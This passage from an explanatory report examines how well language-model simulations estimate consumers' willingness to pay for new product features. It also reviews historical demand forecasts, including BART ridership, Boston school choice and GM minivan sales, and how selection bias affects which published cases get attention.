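Fine-tuning also improved the estimates for several attributes that the examples did include. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 valued fluoride at $9.30 in the survey with new flavours, while people valued it at $2.90. Fine-tuning brought the model's estimate down to about the human level. However, the model still gave larger laptop screens a negative value after fine-tuning on 300 people's answers, even though people preferred larger screens.

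### Tablets and differences between groups

Fine-tuning on laptops did not help with tablets, even though brand, storage, memory and screen size appeared in both surveys. The model's values for a tablet's brand, storage and memory moved further from people's. Its value for screen size got closer in dollars but ended up with the wrong sign.

Brand and colleagues suggest that the memory levels may partly explain the tablet result. The tablets had 4 or 8 GB of memory, while the laptops had 8 to 32 GB, so the model had to extrapolate below the range in its examples. They also note that the model's estimates were least accurate for tablets even before fine-tuning. In this study, fine-tuning worked better for a new feature of a familiar product than for familiar features of a new product.

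The model could not recover differences between groups of buyers either. Brand and colleagues added an income, gender or political party to the prompt and compared the results with those from people in the same groups. They also fine-tuned a separate model on examples that included each person's income and gender. These are the results for the projector.

| Household income | WTP from people | GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning |
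|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | $219 | −$118 | $169 |
| $50,000–$74,999 | $424 | $143 | $169 |
| $75,000–$150,000 | $430 | $637 | $174 |
| Over $150,000 | $142 | $2,787 | $192 |

Before fine-tuning, the model exaggerated the effect of income, and afterwards it showed almost no effect. The human figures are uncertain, especially for the richest group, which had only about 33 people. But the fine-tuned model also showed little of a clearer difference, the one between women and men. Women were willing to pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a Surface laptop, and men $50 less, while the fine-tuned model estimated $57 more for women and $45 more for men.

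Newer models also exaggerate group differences. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer survey questions based on descriptions of real respondents. The descriptions explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's. An analyst who asks a model what rich and poor customers would pay for fast charging will probably get an exaggerated difference between the two groups.

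### How much three features can show

Three features are too few to estimate how often the method works. A method that got the sign right for only 37% of new features would still get all three right about one time in 20. The two flavours are also closely related, so the study is more like two tests than three.

A much simpler method could have predicted the signs for toothpaste. The ordinary survey had already shown that people preferred mint to cinnamon and strawberry. An analyst who assumed they would also dislike other unusual flavours would have been right about cucumber and pancake. Brand and colleagues didn't compare the language model with a rule like this, so it is unclear how much the model added.

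The projector estimate, which would have been harder to guess, differed between the two fine-tuned models, even though they were trained on almost the same answers. The model fine-tuned on examples with income and gender estimated the projector's value at $169 to $196, depending on the group. In the human survey, women valued it at $351 and men at $288. Only the other model's estimate matched the survey. Without the human projector survey, an analyst would have had no way to know which model to trust.

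Whether an error matters depends on the decision. The toothpastes in the survey cost between $0.99 and $2.99. If people's WTP for pancake toothpaste were −$2.40, as the model estimated, it would sell nearly as well as mint at a $2 discount. Their actual WTP was −$7.00, so that discount would still leave it $5 short. A company using the model's estimate would have been right not to launch the flavour at the same price as mint, but would have been misled about how well a discounted version would sell. Brand and colleagues recommend using the method to narrow down ideas before testing them with people, which requires less accuracy than setting a price.

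### Newer models and what they have already read

GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, and the choice of model can matter as much as fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave a value of $333 for the projector, also close to people's value. But newer or larger models were not always better. On the ordinary laptop survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overvalued the MacBook brand by far more than the other models did, and its value for screen size was the furthest from people's.

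Repeating the study with a current model would not be a clean test. Brand and colleagues collected their human answers after OpenAI had released the GPT-3.5 version they used, so that model could not have been trained on the results. But a version of their paper with fine-tuning results was circulating in 2024, and a newer model may have been trained on its findings, such as people's dislike of pancake toothpaste. A good replication would need new features, or at least a model whose training ended before the results appeared.

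The features themselves may not have been new to GPT-3.5. Brand and colleagues call them new and hypothetical but don't check whether the training text discussed them. Lenovo sold a tablet with a built-in projector in 2014, and people have written plenty about projectors. Such text helps a company planning a projector laptop, since the point of using a language model is to draw on it. But the model's success with a projector is then only weak evidence that it would succeed with a feature nobody has written about.

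Public-opinion research suggests that novelty makes models less accurate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues in which simulated answers were within about 4 percentage points of people's on a question that pollsters often ask. On new questions about immigration, the error was 10 to 18 points. Accuracy on familiar attributes may therefore not carry over to a new one, although these were not conjoint questions.

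In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published political conjoint studies with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving each simulated respondent the characteristics of a real one. The models sometimes got the direction of an effect right but did poorly on its size and on differences between groups, and results varied from model to model. Hung and colleagues treat even this performance as an upper bound, because the models may have reproduced published findings from their training data. The original respondents were asked about every attribute, so the study doesn't test how well models estimate the value of one that respondents weren't asked about.

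Newer models still don't answer surveys like people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, as survey respondents. Simple classifiers could almost always tell them from people, with a median score of 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such models could still get an average WTP right, but an analyst shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

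### How the description changes the value

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on hotel rooms. Each model acted as a travel assistant and chose one room for a user from each of 240 pairs. Reusens and colleagues compared the resulting WTPs with those from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The table gives values in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over both orders of the rooms.

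| Attribute | Guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 252 | 240 | 352 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 787 | 1,411 | 1,701 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 161 | 258 | 421 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 159 | 378 | 1,273 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 421 | 730 | 1,425 |

Guests valued the view most, but all three models gave it a much lower value than club access. Gemini's values were closest to the guests' for club access, the smartphone and cancellation, but its value for the view was only a third of theirs. Some of the gap could arise because the guests had visited one hotel a decade earlier, while the models were choosing for an unspecified user. The guests had been asked about every attribute in the table.

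The most worrying result for new attributes is that the estimates depended heavily on wording. When Reusens and colleagues deleted the prompt's explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the estimated value of club access fell by about half in all three models. When they added a description of sunsets and famous people's boats to the harbour view, the view's estimated value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. They didn't test the different descriptions on people, who might also have responded to them, though perhaps less strongly.

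A survey can list memory or storage in a word or two, but a new feature usually needs an explanation. If an extra sentence can double a feature's value, an estimate for fast charging may depend on how enthusiastically the analyst describes it. The analyst can at least write several descriptions and compare the estimates. When Reusens and colleagues rephrased the whole question, Gemini's values changed little while Llama's varied widely, so some models need more of this checking than others.

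Other attributes in the question can also change a model's answer. GPT-3.5's answers put the value of fluoride at $4.42 to $4.95 when toothpastes differed only in brand, price and fluoride. The value was $8.20 in a larger survey that also varied flavour, though Brand and colleagues had also changed other parts of the prompt. People valued fluoride at $2.60 to $3.27 across the surveys.

Information about the user had even larger effects. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied WTP for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its choices gave no estimate of WTP for other attributes.

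### Combining a model's answers with people's

An analyst with a few human answers can use them to correct the model's. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, do this in two steps:

1. Ask people and the model the same questions, and estimate the probability that a person chooses each option, given the options' attributes x and the model's choice z. Call the probability for option j g_j(x, z).
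2. Ask the model many more questions. For each one, replace its choice with the estimated human probabilities, and find the part-worths β that maximise the sum of g_j(x, z) × ln P_j(x; β) over all questions and options, where P_j is the logit probability.

A simplified example shows why the first step matters. Suppose a model buys a laptop in 80% of questions. People buy it in 70% of the cases where the model does and in 30% of the cases where it doesn't. The true share of purchases is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If the analyst pools 50 human answers with 1,000 from the model, the estimate is 79%, and adding more model answers pushes it closer to 80%. The corrected method counts each purchase by the model as 0.7 of a purchase and each refusal as 0.3, which gives 62%. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the 70% and 30% from the 50 human answers, so some error remains.

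Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 2020 survey in which 1,971 Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. They combined 50 to 200 human answers with 1,000 answers from various GPT models. For the same accuracy, the method needed 25% to 80% fewer human answers than a survey of people alone. Simply pooling the human and GPT answers did not reduce the number of human answers needed.

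The researchers had to exclude people who rejected every vaccine, because many public models won't generate answers that refuse vaccination. A company or government could not have used those models to represent these people.

Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT had seen the vaccine data during training, but they argue that simple pooling would have worked much better in that case. The failure of simple pooling shows that GPT was not reproducing people's answers accurately, though GPT may still have learned something from the published results.

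Wang and colleagues' human survey varied every vaccine attribute, so they did not estimate the value of one that people weren't asked about. Doing so with their method would require a further assumption, because its first step estimates how people's choices differ from the model's. If no one in the survey saw a laptop with a projector, the analyst has to assume that the model's errors about projectors resemble its errors about other features. This assumption would have failed in Brand and colleagues' study, where GPT-3.5's values for memory and storage were 64% to 90% of people's, but its value for a projector was too high. Scaling up all its values to correct for the low ones would have raised the projector estimate from $1,074 to between $1,190 and $1,680, even further from the human value.

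Extracting more information from the model's answers doesn't remove this limit. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) uses the same vaccine survey and can turn the model's full written response into 3,072 numbers instead of using only its final choice, which could capture how close the model was to choosing another option. But the method still needs human answers to relate those numbers to people's choices.

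#### Amazon's delivery experiments

*Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied Wang and colleagues' correction to an Amazon survey in which people chose among stores with different delivery options. For the one product tested, the researchers kept 10% of the human respondents and simulated the rest. The language model's choices alone gave slightly worse part-worths than the 10% of people alone, but the corrected choices gave clearly better ones. Simple pooling helped only about half as much as the correction, but it can be more useful than it was for vaccines.

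Zhang and colleagues then applied a related correction to a simulation of a real experiment. Amazon had added new features to its fast delivery options in some regions, and the share of orders with same-day delivery fell. The researchers used human results from 10% of the regions to correct the simulation of the others. The corrected simulation predicted a fall of 0.65 percentage points, plus or minus 0.10, and the actual fall in those regions was 0.60.

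Customers in the 10% of regions had already used the new features, so these were not attributes that people had never been asked about. Those regions alone showed a fall of 0.57 points, with a margin of error of 0.27. The simulation seemed mainly to make this estimate more precise, and even that gain depended on the choice of correction. A different correction, trained on the same regions, predicted a fall of 0.39 points with a margin of error of 0.09, a range that excludes the actual result. The margins account for random variation in the data but not for choosing the wrong correction.

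Tigre and Souto would not trust simulated customers without human answers to the question the analyst wants to predict. They distinguish two errors that can look alike in an average. The simulated group may contain the wrong mix of customers, or it may contain the right mix but give answers that real customers of those kinds would not. Giving some simulated customers more weight can correct the first error but not the second. An analyst has no human answers about an unasked attribute, and so cannot detect or correct the second error.

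### Simulated customers built from reviews

The tests so far mostly concern average buyers. An analyst can estimate what one customer wants by giving a model that person's own writing. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors and built a simulated version of each member. When they asked GPT-5.1 to choose between two monitors as one of these members, a search tool supplied that member's most relevant posts.

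This could provide information about attributes that no survey covered. Maria's questionnaire might never have varied weight, but she might have complained online about carrying her laptop. Posts on other subjects could also help, for example by showing that she travelled every week.

To check the simulations, Xuan and colleagues found 163 posts in which someone compared two versions of a feature, such as two types of screen, and said which they preferred. For each post, they gave the model only what the person had written earlier and asked it to predict the preference. They report 87.73% accuracy, but their counts of 149 right and 14 wrong give 91%.

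Both figures are well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but that is a weak baseline. If most forum members prefer the same type of screen, always predicting the popular choice would also beat 50%. The model did correctly predict some unusual preferences, such as one person's choice of a lower resolution over 4K. But people often repeat their opinions online, so their earlier posts in the data may already have stated these preferences, even though no survey had asked about them.

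Xuan and colleagues then had the simulated customers answer a 16-question conjoint survey about size, shape, screen type, refresh rate and resolution. Screen type and resolution mattered most. The researchers didn't ask the real forum members the same questions, so nobody knows whether those results are accurate. The survey also left out price, so it can't be used to estimate WTP for any feature.

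Other attempts to simulate individuals have been less successful. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues that gave models at least 500 earlier survey answers from each person. The correlation between the simulated and real answers was only about 0.20. In the Amazon survey, a model given no information about a customer picked the same option as the customer 42.8% of the time. Adding basic facts such as age and education gave 42.4%, while adding seven of the customer's earlier choices gave 52.4%. A person's past choices seem more useful than a demographic description, but these past choices involved the same attributes as the choices being predicted.

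Researchers could test whether posts reveal the value of an unasked attribute by removing everything a person had written about screen types and then having a language model predict which type that person would choose. This version of the hidden-attribute test would show whether the model can infer a preference or only find one the person has already stated.

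## How forecasts of demand for new products turned out

The most direct way to check a demand forecast is to make it before the product exists and then compare it with what people choose. Few researchers have published such a check. Pathak and Shi (2017), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, tested a forecast of how Boston families would choose schools. They knew of no other study since the 1970s that had published a choice model's predictions before a policy change and then compared them with the outcome.

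In the 1970s, McFadden's team at Berkeley tested the logit model by forecasting how many passengers the BART rail system would attract. The best-known figures from the forecast were almost exactly right, but a fuller set from the same project predicted nearly twice as many passengers as BART attracted. Those errors show more than the well-known figures do about what happens when a new product has attributes that nobody has measured.

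### Forecasting trains from data about buses

In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Train (1977) fitted a logit model to the choices of 771 Bay Area workers who could not yet take BART to work. They drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. Their choices showed that they disliked a minute of walking as much as losing 2.4 minutes' pay, and a minute on a bus as much as losing 0.9 minutes' pay.

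Train then added three new options, because people could reach a BART station on foot, by bus or by car. He could calculate the times and fares for each. Suppose that a commuter can walk to either a bus stop or a BART station and that the fares are the same. With invented times for a round trip, the model's coefficients give these utilities:

Bus = −0.0259 × 80 minutes on board − 0.0689 × 10 minutes' walk − 0.0318 × 30 minutes between buses = −3.7

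BART = −0.0259 × 50 minutes on board − 0.0689 × 20 minutes' walk − 0.0318 × 20 minutes between trains = −3.3

BART's advantage is 0.4, so the model predicts that 60% of such commuters will prefer it to the bus.

The model also needed an alternative-specific constant for each new option. Nobody had chosen BART yet, so Train used the constants for buses. He gave driving to BART the constant for driving to a bus, and he gave reaching BART on foot or by bus the constant for walking to a bus, which is fixed at zero in the model. He therefore assumed that the unmeasured features of a train were worth the same as those of a bus.

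The table compares the forecast with the choices of a sample of workers after BART opened.

| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.19% | 59.53% |
| Shared car | 20.95% | 21.57% |
| Bus, on foot | 11.37% | 10.71% |
| Bus, by car | 2.20% | 1.42% |
| BART, on foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| BART, by bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| BART, by car | 3.94% | 5.20% |

The model predicted that 25.9% of workers would use public transport, and 18.9% did. Most of the excess came from people walking to BART. The actual shares correspond to a sample of 635 workers, four of whom walked to BART, compared with the model's prediction of about 48.

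For BART as a whole, the predicted share was 12.3% and the actual share was 6.8%. The forecast also implied that 61% of passengers would arrive at stations on foot and 32% by car, but 9% arrived on foot and 77% by car. A planner who relied on it would have built far too little parking.

Train investigated three possible causes: the logit formula, features of BART that buses lacked, and mistakes in the data on walking times.

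### The independence assumption

In a logit model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two options:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(V(A) − V(B))

Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. Because of it, Train could add BART by calculating the utility of each new option and putting it into the formula. He did not have to estimate how BART would change the balance between cars and buses.

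As with the two identical 13-inch laptops, the property leads to wrong forecasts when some options are close substitutes. Suppose that 75% of commuters drive and 25% take the bus, and a city opens a train line that commuters regard as just another bus. The logit formula gives new shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, so public transport's share rises from 25% to 40%. But the drivers would have no reason to switch, so the train would take half of the bus passengers and public transport would still have 25%.

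This could explain why the model predicted too much public transport. To test this, Train estimated two other models from the data collected before BART opened. In both, a commuter first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and using public transport. Those who choose public transport then decide which kind to use. In the first step, one model represents public transport by the attributes of only the kind the commuter is most likely to choose, while the other combines the attributes of every available kind.

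The ordinary logit model overpredicted public transport use by 37%. The model that used only the most likely option overpredicted it by 35%, and the one that combined all the options by 22%. If the independence assumption had been the main problem, these last two models should have done much better. Train concluded that the assumption was not a primary cause of the errors, though it might have contributed.

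The second model removed about two-fifths of the excess, so the contribution may not have been small. But these models mainly correct the total for public transport, and a better total would not have fixed the largest error, which was in how passengers reached BART. The original model predicted that 29% of public transport users would walk to BART, but the actual figure was 3%.

### Features that buses lacked

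Train next considered whether commuters might value the same attribute differently for BART than for buses, which the earlier data could not show. A minute on board might be less unpleasant because the trains were more comfortable, and waiting might be easier indoors. Walking to a station might be worse than walking to a bus stop because car parks surrounded many stations.

He tested these ideas by fitting new models to the choices people made after BART opened. He found no statistically significant difference between trains and buses in how commuters valued time on board, walking, the wait for the first vehicle or waits between vehicles. This is fairly weak evidence that they valued them equally, because the sample contained only 43 BART passengers and a difference would have had to be large to show up.

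BART might also have had features with no equivalent on a bus, and their combined effect would appear in the constants. If walking to BART had the same unmeasured advantages and disadvantages as walking to a bus, the constant for walking to BART in the new model should have been close to zero, the value Train had borrowed, but it was significantly lower.

The missing disadvantage may have been equivalent to another 37 minutes of walking every day. This rough estimate treats all commuters as alike and uses a constant of about −2.55, which is what it would take to reduce the share who walked to BART from 7.53% to 0.63%. With this constant, the commuter in the example would prefer BART to the bus about 10% of the time instead of 60%.

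The constant does not show why commuters stayed away. They may have disliked the car parks or the neighbourhoods around the stations, or been generally reluctant to walk that far. The error in the borrowed constant of zero, which had looked neutral, was larger than the effect of any time saving in the example.

### Mistakes in the walking times

The third possible cause was the journey-time data rather than people's preferences. Train obtained journey times from computer simulations of the transport network. Planners had already built one simulation of the 1965 network and another of the network they expected in 1980. Train used an adjusted version of the 1965 simulation for 1972, before BART opened, but had to use the 1980 simulation for 1975.

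The 1980 simulation contained many bus lines that did not yet exist. The researchers deleted those lines but did not lengthen the walks to the nearest bus stop. On average, walks to the bus were 1.78 times as long in the pre-BART data as in the post-BART data, although bus services had hardly changed. The walks in the later data were evidently too short, which would make buses look more attractive than they were.

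Train did not yet have corrected walking times, so he could not rerun the forecast. Instead he checked whether its errors were consistent with the data understating walks to bus stops. He first removed the option of walking to BART, and the four people who had chosen it, so that its large error would not affect the rest. The model still predicted too many bus passengers, but its forecast for people who drove to BART was almost exactly right (5.29%, compared with an actual 5.23%). This was consistent with the explanation, because planners knew where the BART stations were and could calculate the walks to them fairly accurately. He called his conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the tests with hand-calculated times.

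A forecast combines estimated values with a description of the new product, and an error in the description can look just like an error in the values. Someone who saw only the bus figures might have concluded that commuters disliked buses more than the model implied and adjusted the part-worths, even though the original estimates may have been right.

### Where the famous 6.3% came from

McFadden (2002) reports a much better result in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*. He says his team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips and that it carried 6.2% in 1975. The official forecast was about 15%, which McFadden describes as a loose use of gravity models mixed with some enthusiasm for BART. Gravity models predict travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. Popular accounts, including one on the economics website Econlib, repeat the contrast between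 the two forecasts.

These figures are easier to reconcile with Train's 12.3% when we compare them with the forecast he made after removing the option of walking to BART. The table gives predicted and actual shares, with the different ways of reaching buses and BART added together.

| Journey to work | Train, all options | Train, without walking to BART | McFadden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.2% / 59.5% | 55.8% / 59.9% | 55.8% / 59.9% |
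| Shared car | 21.0% / 21.6% | 22.9% / 21.7% | 22.9% / 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% / 12.1% | 14.9% / 12.2% | 14.9% / 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% / 6.8% | 6.3% / 6.2% | 6.3% / 6.2% |

McFadden's eight numbers match those in the middle column, so the famous forecast seems to be the one that leaves out the option the model predicted least accurately.

Removing that option was a reasonable way to diagnose the errors. Train wanted to know how well the model predicted the other choices, and it predicted them fairly well. But nobody could have made this forecast before BART opened, because both the reason for dropping the walkers and the identity of the four people to drop came from the later data. In 1972, the same method would have produced about 12.3%. That is closer to the truth than the official 15%, although the official figure covered all work trips and Train's covered only a sample.

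McFadden acknowledges that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. He does not mention in his article that the 6.3% excludes people who walked to BART. In a passage that Pathak and Shi quote, he also calls the accuracy lucky given the forecast's standard errors. The actual 6.2% represents 39 people, so chance alone could easily have moved it by a percentage point or two.

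In the full results, the trade-offs that commuters made between time and money before BART were still useful afterwards, but the constant borrowed from an existing product was badly wrong for one of the three new options. Analysts could not have told from the earlier data which one it would be. The 6.3% alone makes part-worths seem to transfer to a new product much better than this, as if an analyst could describe a train in terms of time and money and predict its share of commuters to within a fraction of a percentage point.

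### School choice in Boston

Train's test was easier than a real forecast in one respect. He applied the model to a sample of people interviewed after BART opened, so he already knew their incomes, households and cars. A company or government forecasting demand also has to predict who its customers will be.

Boston's school reform tested both. Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and families ranked the elementary schools in their zone and a few others. To send children to schools closer to home, the city then gave each family its own list, which included every school within a mile and the nearest schools in various tiers of quality. For a typical child entering K1, the first of two kindergarten grades, the reform removed 16 options, added three and kept nine.

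Pathak and Shi, who had advised the city on the reform, published their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) before families submitted their choices. This prevented them from trying several models later and reporting whichever came closest.

Their main forecasts came from a logit model of how families had ranked schools in earlier years. The model included the distance to each school, its test scores, the racial mix of its pupils and whether the child had a sibling there. It also had a constant for each school, which captured things like reputation and safety. They compared the model with a simple rule that required no estimation. Under the rule, families put a child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then programmes for children learning English if the child needed one. After that, they preferred schools in a better tier and, within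 a tier, the closest one.

The city cared about children's chances of getting into a good school, how far they would travel and how many would have no place after the first round. The table shows the forecasting errors, with those for 14 neighbourhoods combined into one number. The last two columns show what the errors would have been if Pathak and Shi had known exactly who would apply.

| Outcome | Simple rule | Logit | Simple rule, actual applicants | Logit, actual applicants |
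|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good school, K1 | 26% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Chance of a good school, K2 | 13% | 15% | 22% | 12% |
| Distance in miles, K1 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Distance in miles, K2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

In the original forecasts, the logit model was clearly better for K1 but no better overall for K2, the second kindergarten grade. With the actual applicants, it was better on every line, though only slightly for children without a place.

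#### Who would apply

The forecasts were wrong about who would apply and who would be eligible for some programmes, errors that did not involve preferences between schools. More children than expected continued from K1 to K2, and fewer new children applied to either grade. The city had also changed the language test that decided who could join programmes for English learners, and fewer children qualified under the new test.

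To check how much of the error this explained, Pathak and Shi combined their forecast of the number of applicants with the choices families actually made. For K1, the error in the number of children without a place was 22, the same as in the original forecast, so knowing families' choices in advance would not have improved that prediction.

The simple rule did well in K2 partly because its mistakes cancelled. It overstated how much families cared about a school's tier, and the error in the assumed applicants happened to push the results the other way. With the correct applicants, its error in predicting the chance of getting a good school rose from 13% to 22%. On the final K2 figures alone, the rule appeared to describe families at least as well as the model did.

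An earlier test by Pathak and Shi had not revealed the problem. It used 2012 data to predict 2013, when the lists of schools stayed the same. For the chance of a good school in K2, the logit model's error was 5%, compared with 31% for the rule. The logit model's error tripled in the reform year, mostly because the applicants changed in ways they had not between 2012 and 2013.

#### What families wanted

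The preferences estimated before the reform held up well. Pathak and Shi estimated the model again from choices made after the reform. When applied to the actual applicants, the new estimates predicted the outcomes no better than the old ones. The city had also started showing families each school's tier on a website, but this seems to have changed their choices very little.

The logit model was much better at predicting each school's popularity than at predicting individual families' choices. With the actual K1 applicants, it predicted the wrong first choice for 54% of families, compared with 59% for the simple rule. But on average, only 20% of its predicted first choices in a neighbourhood would have had to change to match the schools' actual shares, compared with 41% for the rule. A second model, which let tastes vary randomly between families as hierarchical Bayes does, had almost the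 same errors. Pathak and Shi think their detailed data on each family may have left little for the random variation to explain.

The stability of these preferences is little evidence of how people would value attributes they were never asked about, because the reform introduced no new attributes. Distance, test scores and siblings mattered before and after. The schools also already existed, so the analyst could estimate each school's constant from earlier families' data and did not have to borrow it from something else, as was necessary for walking to BART. Only about 10% of the schools that K1 families ranked in their top five under the new plan would have been unavailable to them under the old one.

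#### Whether the errors would have changed the decision

A forecast with large errors can still lead to the right choice if it ranks the options correctly. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans that Boston had considered, for each outcome in each neighbourhood. They could not observe outcomes under the rejected plans, so their standard was the logit model with the later choices and applicants.

Forecasts using the old preferences and the actual applicants reversed 5% of the comparisons between plans. Forecasts using the old preferences and the old applicants reversed 16%, and Pathak and Shi write that the city might have chosen a different plan. The simple rule reversed 32%, and guessing would reverse half. Comparing the rule with the logit model favours the model, because the standard was also a logit forecast, but the difference between 5% and 16% does not depend on the rule.

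Pathak and Shi (2018) are more cautious than they were in the 2017 version of the paper. In 2017 they emphasised that such models can work well if the analyst has accurate forecasts of everything else. In 2018 they added that predicting the outcome of a reform accurately "remains an elusive goal", even with unusually rich data and a simple change. Both are fair readings of the same results, which are somewhat reassuring for an analyst interested in preferences. But a school district that needs to know how many classrooms to open also has to predict who will apply.

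### Conjoint answers and minivan sales

The BART and Boston models used real choices from the past. A conjoint forecast can also fail because people don't buy what they chose in the survey.

In *Reality Check*, Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2008) tested this with data from General Motors. In 2003, the company had asked 199 people interested in minivans to make 12 choices each among three invented models that differed in price, styling and brand. Feit and colleagues used the answers to predict which of 12 real minivans people bought during the 2004 model year. They then combined the survey with the purchases of 2,356 buyers, and tested every version of the forecast on another 4,514 buyers.

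The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each method gave to the minivan each person bought. This mean heavily penalises a method for giving a very low probability to a minivan that someone bought.

| Method | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Conjoint survey alone | 7.0% |
| Overall market shares | 8.4% |
| Survey and purchases | 8.6% |
| Survey, purchases and buyers' characteristics | 11.7% |

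The conjoint model did worse than using each minivan's market share. It even did worse than treating all 12 minivans as equally likely, which would score 8.3%.

Most of the problem was in the brand values. Adding the purchase data changed many of them substantially but gave little reason to change the values of price and styling. Feit and colleagues suggest that people think about brands differently when they are actively shopping and gathering information. The survey's short list of attributes may also have contributed. Each brand sold one minivan, so a brand's value in the purchase data also includes its seats, engine, reliability and dealers, whereas in the survey the brand was only a name. Like BART's constants, the brand terms stood for everything unmeasured, and in both cases these were the terms that transferred badly.

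The survey's price range may also have hurt the forecast. Its prices started at $20,000, but the average price buyers paid was lower for most of the minivans, and as low as about $10,000 for one, so the model had to extrapolate.

The 11.7% is less impressive than it looks because it relies on buyers' characteristics, mainly their reasons for the purchase, such as the warranty or the country of origin, which they gave after buying. Someone who had just bought a minivan with an unusually long warranty might well tick "warranty" without having thought much about it beforehand. A company planning a new minivan would have no data on purchases of it or on buyers' reasons. Without buyers' characteristics, the combined model scored 8.6%, barely better than market shares.

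These results show that a model can predict survey answers well but purchases badly. On the survey itself, the conjoint model scored 39%, compared with 33% for guessing. The results come from one survey of 199 people about one kind of car, so they don't show that conjoint forecasts usually fail.

### New combinations and new attributes

None of the options in the minivan study had a new attribute. Buyers already knew the brands, had seen the styling and understood the prices. If the conjoint model had predicted sales accurately, the result would have supported its estimates for those three attributes, but not for an attribute that nobody had tested.

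The same distinction applies to Marriott's Courtyard hotels, a standard success story in marketing, which the company designed with the help of a large conjoint study in the 1980s. The chain was new, but it combined features that travellers knew from other hotels, such as rooms, restaurants and pools. Its success is evidence that part-worths can help a company combine familiar features. That offers some encouragement to a manufacturer that wants to add up the values of a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, but not to one that wants to price fast charging.

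The BART forecasts come closest to testing unasked attributes, but the test is only partial. Commuters already knew about travel time, fares and walking, and the model's values for these seem to have transferred reasonably well. The earlier data did not capture whatever put people off walking to BART. The forecast for walking there was 12 times too high, but the forecasts for reaching BART by bus and by car, which also used borrowed constants, were only 13% and 24% too low. Three options from one rail system are far too few to show how large such errors usually are.

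The language-model estimates for a built-in projector and pancake toothpaste involved attributes that were missing from the fine-tuning data, but Brand and colleagues compared those estimates with survey answers. If the minivan results are typical, agreement with a survey does not guarantee agreement with sales.

### Whether published cases favour successes

A company has little reason to publish a forecast that failed, and it may not want competitors to learn from one that succeeded. The Courtyard study became well known because the hotels did well. Other companies may have run similar studies before launching products that failed, and their forecasts would be just as relevant to judging how often the method works.

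Selection can also happen within a single project, as it did with BART. Train published all the shares, including the one that was 12 times too high, in the proceedings of a transport conference. The version that became famous leaves out that option, so readers got too favourable an impression without anyone having to hide anything.

Economists have published some cases in which forecasts failed. Pathak and Shi mention a 2006 study by Peters, which found that simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict ticket prices afterwards. They also mention a 2011 study in which Misra and Nair used a model to design a pay scheme and found that the results matched its predictions. Researchers chose which cases to study, so these examples don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

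A fairer sample would include every forecast of a certain kind, however it turned out. Reviews of transport forecasts come closer to this, because governments pay for many transport projects and sometimes check the forecasts. *Empirical Accuracy of Travel Forecasts*, an online guide, describes three reports since 1989 in which the US Federal Transit Administration compared predictions with outcomes for projects it had helped fund. According to the guide, most reviews of transport forecasts have found large errors, usually in the optimistic direction, and little improvement over time. The forecasts used many different methods, and some came from people who wanted the project to go ahead, so the reviews are weak evidence about choice models in particular. But they suggest that BART's 6.3% is a poor guide to the accuracy of a typical forecast.

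Even a complete record of finished projects would be a selected sample, because organisations tend to go ahead with the ideas that have the best forecasts. Suppose a laptop maker considers many new features. Buyers' WTP for them is normally distributed, with a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $30. The forecasts are unbiased across all the features, but their errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of $30. Half of the variation in the forecasts is therefore error, so a feature with a forecast of $100 has an expected value of 40 + 0.5 × (100 − 40) = $70. If the company launches such features, they will fall short of their forecasts by $30 on average, even though nobody exaggerated.

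Features with a forecast of −$20 would be worth $10 on average, but the company would not launch them, so it would never learn from sales that the forecasts were too low. Published comparisons can make forecasting look better than it is, because people prefer to report successes. They can also make it look more optimistic than it is, because only ideas with high forecasts reach the market. There are too few cases available to tell which effect is larger.

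## Testing an estimate before relying on it

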